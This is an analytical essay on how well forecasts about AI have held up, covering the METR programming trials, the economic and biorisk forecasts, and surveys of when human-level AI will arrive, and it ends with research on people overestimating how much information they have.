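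Todd's ranking puts the groups almost exactly in order of how fast they expected AI to move. Because most of the surprises in this period were of faster progress than expected, the groups that forecast the most progress would have come nearest the truth even without any special insight. The XPT data have the same weakness. The domain experts put more probability than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, which might reflect better knowledge of AI or simply higher expectations. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the experts gave lower probabilities on questions where progress was slower than expected. The climate questions come closest to such a test, and there the domain experts were more over-optimistic than the superforecasters on both hydrogen and carbon capture.

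## How accurate forecasts of AI's effects have been

A forecast of what AI will do to jobs, growth or public safety combines two predictions: how capable AI systems will become, and what will happen once they are that capable. The effects depend on more than capability, because companies, hospitals and regulators decide how quickly people start using a new system, and most jobs include tasks that it can't do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, complain that public debate often conflates the two predictions. Because they are separate, someone can underestimate how capable AI systems will become and still overestimate their effects.

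Suppose an economist gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some level of ability by 2030, and a 50% chance of causing mass layoffs if it does. If layoffs can't happen unless AI reaches that level, her forecast for layoffs is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A colleague who puts the two chances at 80% and 12.5% also arrives at 10%. If AI then reaches that level early, she has to raise her forecast to 50%, but he only has to raise his to 12.5%. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well they forecast effects.

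The best-known forecast of AI's effects is about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as a miss. The claim about ability is harder to settle than the one about jobs, because a program can beat radiologists at finding one disease in one type of scan and be no help with the rest of their work, such as advising other doctors.

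### A trial with experienced programmers

Programming offers a much better test, because researchers collected forecasts of a specific experiment's result and then ran the experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code.

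Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task, so nobody could tailor a task to the result of the toss. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

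The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

| Forecast or result | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
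| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but every group's average forecast lay far outside that range. The experts gave single best guesses without intervals, so the trial measured the size of their errors but not whether they were overconfident. All 88 experts forecast the same quantity, so their shared error counts as one miss rather than 88.

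The experts may have relied too heavily on earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The average of those figures is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted. That could be a coincidence, but averaging earlier results would be a natural way to make such a forecast. But the earlier experiments used artificial tasks, such as building a very basic web server. The experts knew that this trial involved experienced developers working on huge projects they knew well, and they seem to have made little allowance for the difference.

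More surprisingly, the developers still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time after doing 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so experience alone does little to correct a wrong belief about the difference.

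Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten information about each project. Most of these would matter less for someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and the researchers warn against applying the result to programmers in general.

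### Later evidence on programmers

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

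METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and a lower wage of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help them, so the tasks they withheld were probably ones with large gains.

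The second trial changes what is known about AI tools more than it changes the forecasters' record. All the groups were forecasting the result of the 2025 trial, and all were wrong. The developers' forecast of 24% would have been reasonable for the returning developers a few months later, while the experts' forecasts of 38% or 39% would still have been at the very edge of the interval. It is still unclear how much AI now speeds up experienced developers, and this is becoming harder to measure because fewer of them are willing to do half their work without AI.

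Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even if the project has little need for it.

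METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The survey's median answers were a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2.5 times for March 2027. METR hopes to question the same people again, but that would only compare a forecast with another self-report.

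Some forecasts of AI's effect on AI research have been too low. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

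Anthropic's employees, by contrast, estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This doesn't mean the company progresses 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR also thinks its benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement, and gives a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The low forecasts look wrong, but it's unclear by how much.

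### Work, revenue and growth

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, as measured by a survey of working-age adults published with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Manifold prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lists their forecasts as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd gives the actual figure for the end of 2025 as 5.7%. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so the experts had in effect forecast a year without growth.

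The forecast missed by a small margin, 1.7 percentage points. In a note on *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the St. Louis Fed warns that it revised its 2024 results after changing the order of the survey questions. If reordering the questions can change the results, a miss of a point or two is weak evidence about a forecaster. AI may also have saved little time in an hour counted as "assisted." The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 cannot be checked yet.

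Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low by a wider margin. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion by July, so their forecast could only prove right if revenue fell. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may be too high, but it will not be settled until December.

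AI has spread faster than these groups expected, but Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters predicted, it has had no large effect on GDP or employment. Both can be true because the AI companies are still small relative to the economy. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion in sales would be about a third of one percent, even if every customer were American. Forecasting no large effect over a year or two was also fairly easy, since national output and employment rarely change abruptly.

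Karger and colleagues collected the most detailed forecasts of AI's future effects. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post about it. Respondents forecast how they expected the economy to turn out, and then how it would turn out under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

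The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private firms. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the decades that earlier technologies took to change the economy. Even under the rapid scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5%. The AI specialists expected more growth than the economists did. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement attributes this partly to self-interest.

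Economists were much less sure about work. Under rapid progress, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the range from their 10th to their 90th percentile as 45.5% to 61%, taken from the paper's tables. That range covers everything from millions of people leaving the workforce to almost no change. It is hard to call such a wide range overconfident, though nobody can yet tell whether it is wide enough.

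Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run is mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI will arrive. Faster progress on benchmarks would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

Almost none of these economic forecasts have resolved, because they concern 2030 and 2050. Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years hasn't resolved either. When the dates arrive, economists may still disagree about AI's part in the outcome. For example, if unemployment were 15% in 2030, they might disagree about whether AI caused the rise. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update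 puts the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

### Biological risk

Forecasts about biological risk have been wrong in both directions within about a year. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most thought it would take years, but an existing system had already done it. A high test score does not by itself show that a system is dangerous, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on judgment that written instructions rarely convey.

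Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that remaining step in a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that imitate the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 both internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Five people with the internet alone (6.6%) and four who also had AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The difference could easily be due to chance.

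For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of this result in advance from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast or result | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
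| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. If the overall median had been right, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the virologists knew the laboratory work best. With so few forecasters, the differences between these groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Still, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI more than domain experts did. Both results are what one would expect if superforecasters tend to predict less change from AI whatever the question.

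There is weaker evidence that the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps. Superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, and virologists expected it to raise the rate by about a third. The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results were compatible with both forecasts. The interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, where 1 means no difference. People with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists may therefore have been about right on the size of AI's help and badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed at all. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular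 biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, similarly reports signs of a modest effect and some confidence that there was no large one.

Unlike the programmers, the beginners who had AI lowered their opinion of how much it had helped between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. One difference is that the beginners could see their experiments fail, whereas the programmers usually finished their tasks and could judge AI's help only by their sense of time.

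Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts are unresolved because the published results cover only models from mid-2025. A repeat could show fairly soon whether forecasters have overcorrected. The outbreak forecast is almost impossible to check, because at 0.3% a year such an event would happen about once in 330 years, and a 2028 without one would be consistent with a chance of 0.2%, 0.3% or even 3%.

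## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI for calibration. A calibration curve needs many resolved questions, but human-level AI will arrive at most once, and most of the forecast dates are still in the future. When a forecast falls due, researchers may also disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, as they already do. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked a small sample of 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it was impossible.

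Researchers can run some weaker tests. They can check a few old predictions whose dates have passed, whether people give compatible answers to differently worded questions, and how much people's forecasts move from year to year. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because two incompatible forecasts can't both be right, while someone who always answers "2050" is consistent but may be badly wrong.

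### Predictions whose dates have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

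All three dates passed without human-level AI. None of the predictions included a probability. People still repeat them because famous men made them and were wrong, so they are a poor sample of what experts believed.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from 257 predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They reduced each to a single year and compared experts' predictions with non-experts', and predictions that had already failed with those still open. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma,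 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, quotes this phrase.

The comparison with non-experts was based on a misread column. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had misread recorded how each person supported the prediction, for example by appealing to an expert's authority. They accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, it found that people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The RAND review repeats the original finding without this correction.

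The finding that current forecasts resemble past failed ones still holds, but it is modest. People have wrongly predicted for decades that human-level AI was "about 20 years away", which is a reason to distrust that forecast now. This history doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since a repeated forecast may eventually come true.

### Tasks, occupations, years and probabilities

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at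 such venues.

For the main question, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without disruption. Other respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. The occupation dates for the 2022 and 2023 rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024).

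| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers calculate these years from each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. They fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, combine the curves and find the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining require judgement calls. The single year also does not show the extent of the disagreement AI Impacts found among individual respondents.

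The gap between the two columns is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in the latest survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted himself. But it assigned the questions at random, and with this many respondents chance can't explain so large a gap.

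In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts defined both milestones by what machines could do and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. This counts against Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that automating all labour takes longer because companies must also adopt the technology. The earlier questions are a likelier cause of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That brings the hardest cases to mind, while "every task" is abstract enough for people to overlook them. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large.

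AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two forms. Some people named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines reaching the milestone, and others gave the chance of this happening within a fixed number of years. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance by 2045 should answer "2045" to the first version and, if asked about 2045, "50%" to the second. But people who give probabilities imply later dates than people who give years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

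Many respondents probably work out an answer on the spot based on the question's wording. If they had a settled estimate, both versions would produce roughly the same answer. The shift from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than the effect of rewording the question. It may still be real, since AI Impacts used nearly the same wording each time and a constant bias would cancel out, but it would be a mistake to treat 2042 as a date that AI researchers have in mind.

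The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a stricter test, because the same people answered several related questions. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts gave a median probability of 15% that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. The organisers defined this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the experts also gave a 5% chance of growth that fast by 2100. The chance for 2100 can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100.

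The superforecasters' answers about AGI are also inconsistent. About 26% of them gave it at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey, unlike the earlier tournament, did not reward accuracy, so some of the inconsistency may come from people answering quickly. In the tournament, they had given a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but afterwards they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. These two forecasts are compatible because advanced AI was defined less demandingly. A system had to pass a two-hour Turing test (persuading judges that it is human), answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game. AGI had to replace human labour completely and cheaply, or transform the world as much as that would.

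### How far the dates have moved

In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents put the 50% date for AI being able to do every task at 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, the researchers' date was 2042, only 18 years away. A forecaster with the same median in 2016 might have thought that human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived. If she learned nothing new and it had not arrived by 2024, her median would still be 45 years away, in 2069. The researchers' date was 27 years earlier than that. The gap would be smaller for a forecaster who expected the yearly chance to rise over time.

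All three revisions since 2016 were towards earlier dates. People who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should revise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that forecasters had been ignoring information. However, three revisions are a short run, and each round had different respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six venues instead of two.

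The apparent shift of two decades depends partly on which survey one starts from, and it looks smaller when measured from an older one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' most recent date is about the same. However, Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar, since their machine had to do only most human professions as well as a typical person, and they surveyed a different mix of people.

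Forecasts on Metaculus have changed less regularly. Hadshar reports that in October 2022 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in 2028 and a more demanding version in 2040. In July 2026 the dates were August 2028 and October 2032. In between, the date for the weak version moved earlier, then later again between 2025 and mid-2026. One possible reason for the later move is that the question depends on a few very specific tests, which developers may have little reason to run even if their systems could pass.

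Forecasters should change their probabilities when evidence arrives, but there is a limit to how much a calibrated forecaster's probability should move on average. If she starts at probability p, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the question resolves. For a starting probability of 20%, that is 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% reaches that total, since 0.4² = 0.16. One forecaster can exceed the average by bad luck, but a group whose members keep jumping from 20% to 60% and back is reacting too strongly to news.

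### The current spread

Recent forecasts run from 2027 to 2098, but they concern different events and some come with conditions.

| Who forecast, and when | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
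| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as for the LEAP experts | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes set tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and an Atari game | None | August 2028 |
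| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The LEAP dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives this an 80% chance, and the experts' median date if it happens is 2050. The experts therefore see roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that the panel will agree by 2050, and their unconditional median is later.

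Answers to questions about what panelists will say have been misreported before. According to a note on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute had to correct a result that it had presented as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had instead predicted that 23% of panelists would say the world looked most like the rapid scenario. If every expert were certain of that 23% share, they would put the chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario at zero.

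Differing definitions explain only some of the spread. Besides their 2027 date for an AI researcher, the AI Futures team give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts place a similar event around 2050.

Timing explains some of the difference, because the team changed its forecasts sharply after LEAP's spring round. In April 2025, the team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2028 for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In August 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and said it was "somewhat more confident" because its model and evidence had improved.

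Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates much further. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

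If METR is right, that is strong evidence that the August forecasts were overprecise, though they would look much better at the low end of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong but could not establish why. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, sees an urgent need for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

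The team's simple extrapolations give new dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model gives February 2027 using only the runs that match METR's estimate. These methods rely largely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

OpenAI's data point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real internal tasks that the company's AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, so the disagreement is partly about which company to look at.

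In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi takes a position between them, giving a little under a 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, given what the AI companies were already saying.

### Comparing forecasts that nobody can score

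Sarma and colleagues explain why a good forecasting record on other questions is not enough to decide whose AI forecasts to believe. Forecasters may be well calibrated on precise questions about next year but poorly calibrated on vague ones about the 2040s. Nobody has evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The review synthesizes other people's work, and language models drafted most of the text, which the named authors checked and revised. Its account of the calibration problem is sound, but it does not try to measure how badly calibrated anyone is.

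People can compare forecasts before they resolve by examining the reasons behind them and what those reasons imply for the next few years. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to a few open questions. One is whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough or whether human-level AI needs new ideas. They suggest watching whether the next, much larger systems can handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, rather than watching benchmark scores, which all sides expect to keep rising. Another question is how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research. The best evidence on this is the share of that research AI already does, but AI companies hold most of that evidence, which limits what outsiders can learn.

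Near-term results can shift the odds between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2028 for human-level AI and gives an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI will complete eight-hour tasks four times out of five. Another has a median of 2050 and gives the same result a 20% chance. If the two views start at even odds, the odds in favour of the first rise to four to one if AI reaches that level by then and fall to one to four if it doesn't.

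Near-term results can show which group forecasts better only where the groups' forecasts differ. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5, so the result will be almost no help in judging which group is better. Their median dates for an eight-hour horizon were further apart, at 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even that result may not settle the longer-term disagreement, because someone who thinks human-level AI needs a new idea can accept that AI reached an eight-hour horizon sooner than expected and still not expect human-level AI until 2050.

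Comparing reasons also requires forecasters to state them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says it could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development, or later if computing power runs short around 2028 or long-term memory proves difficult. He also allows some probability that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He separately forecasts how long such AI would take to do half of those jobs in practice, and gives an even chance that it would take less than ten years. A reader who disagrees with any of these steps can see how the date would change, which wouldn't be possible if he had given only the year 2034.

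AI Futures' forecast of 2027 will probably be the first in the table to be tested. If 2027 passes without a deliberate slowdown and companies still need their human researchers, that will count against the team. But Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments agree to one, the forecast's condition of no slowdown won't be met, and nobody will be able to score it.

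## Evidence that people overestimate the information they have

Because AI companies keep much of their evidence private, most forecasters see only part of it. They can avoid overconfidence by stating a wider range or a less extreme probability, but only if they notice that important facts are missing. Psychologists have tested whether people notice such gaps, using subjects such as school policy, trivia, pens and zippers.

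### The school-merger experiment

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) coined the title phrase for people's assumption that they know enough, and tested the idea in an experiment. In their example, a driver honks at a car that stays at a stop sign, unaware that a mother is pushing a stroller across the road in front of it. Both drivers would agree that nobody should run over a pedestrian, but the driver behind doesn't know that one is crossing and doesn't suspect that any information is missing.

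In June 2023 the researchers had 1,261 people in the United States read an online article about a fictional school whose local water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group of 252 people read seven points: three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Another 503 read only the neutral fact and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral fact and the arguments for staying separate. Nobody told these two groups that anything was missing.

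| Measure | All seven points | Arguments for merging only | Arguments for separation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended merging | 55% | about 88% | about 23% |
| Own ability to decide well (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Share of other people expected to agree | 62% | 68% | 65% |

Participants also rated whether their information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. The average rating was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings from people with all the information and people with about half differed by 0.00 (confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022), so any real difference is tiny. People with half the information were more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 against 65 for the control group.

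Each group expected most people to agree with its choice. Participants who had read only the case for separation mostly recommended it, and expected about 65% of people to choose as they had. In the control group, 45% recommended separation.

### What happened when people read the missing half

After making their recommendations, half of the people who had read a one-sided article read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would persist, and most people did keep their view (64% of those who first read the case for merging and 68% of those who first read the case for separation). But the researchers report that these groups' overall recommendations became indistinguishable from the control group's.

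Both results can be true because about a third of each group switched, mostly in opposite directions. Of every 100 people who first read the case for merging, about 88 recommended it. If 36 of them then switched to separation, 52 would still recommend merging. Of every 100 who first read the case for separation, about 23 recommended merging. If 32 others then switched to merging, 55 would recommend it. Some people in each group probably switched in the other direction, which would leave the groups further apart. But even if supporters of both views within each group had been equally likely to switch, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 65 percentage points to about 20.

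The combined figure for the two groups is less informative. At the end, 52% of them recommended merging, close to the control group's 55%. But about 55% of them had already recommended it before reading the second article, because the two one-sided articles had pushed people in opposite directions. The combined figure would have matched the control group's even if nobody had changed their mind, so the evidence of learning has to come from how many people switched within each group.

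Participants probably learned more easily here than people do in many real disputes, because few people have a strong prior opinion about an imaginary school. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with an older experiment on capital punishment, in which people with strong opinions held on to them when they read mixed evidence.

### How much the experiment proves

The participants may not have made a mistake. Someone who receives an article from a researcher can reasonably assume that it contains what matters, and in most studies that assumption would be right. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will find the result obvious, or think that they set up the experiment to guarantee it. They reply that people in real life often have no way of knowing what is missing, and that social media feeds are just as one-sided. This defends the experiment's realism well, but it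 doesn't show that the participants should have realised their article might be incomplete.

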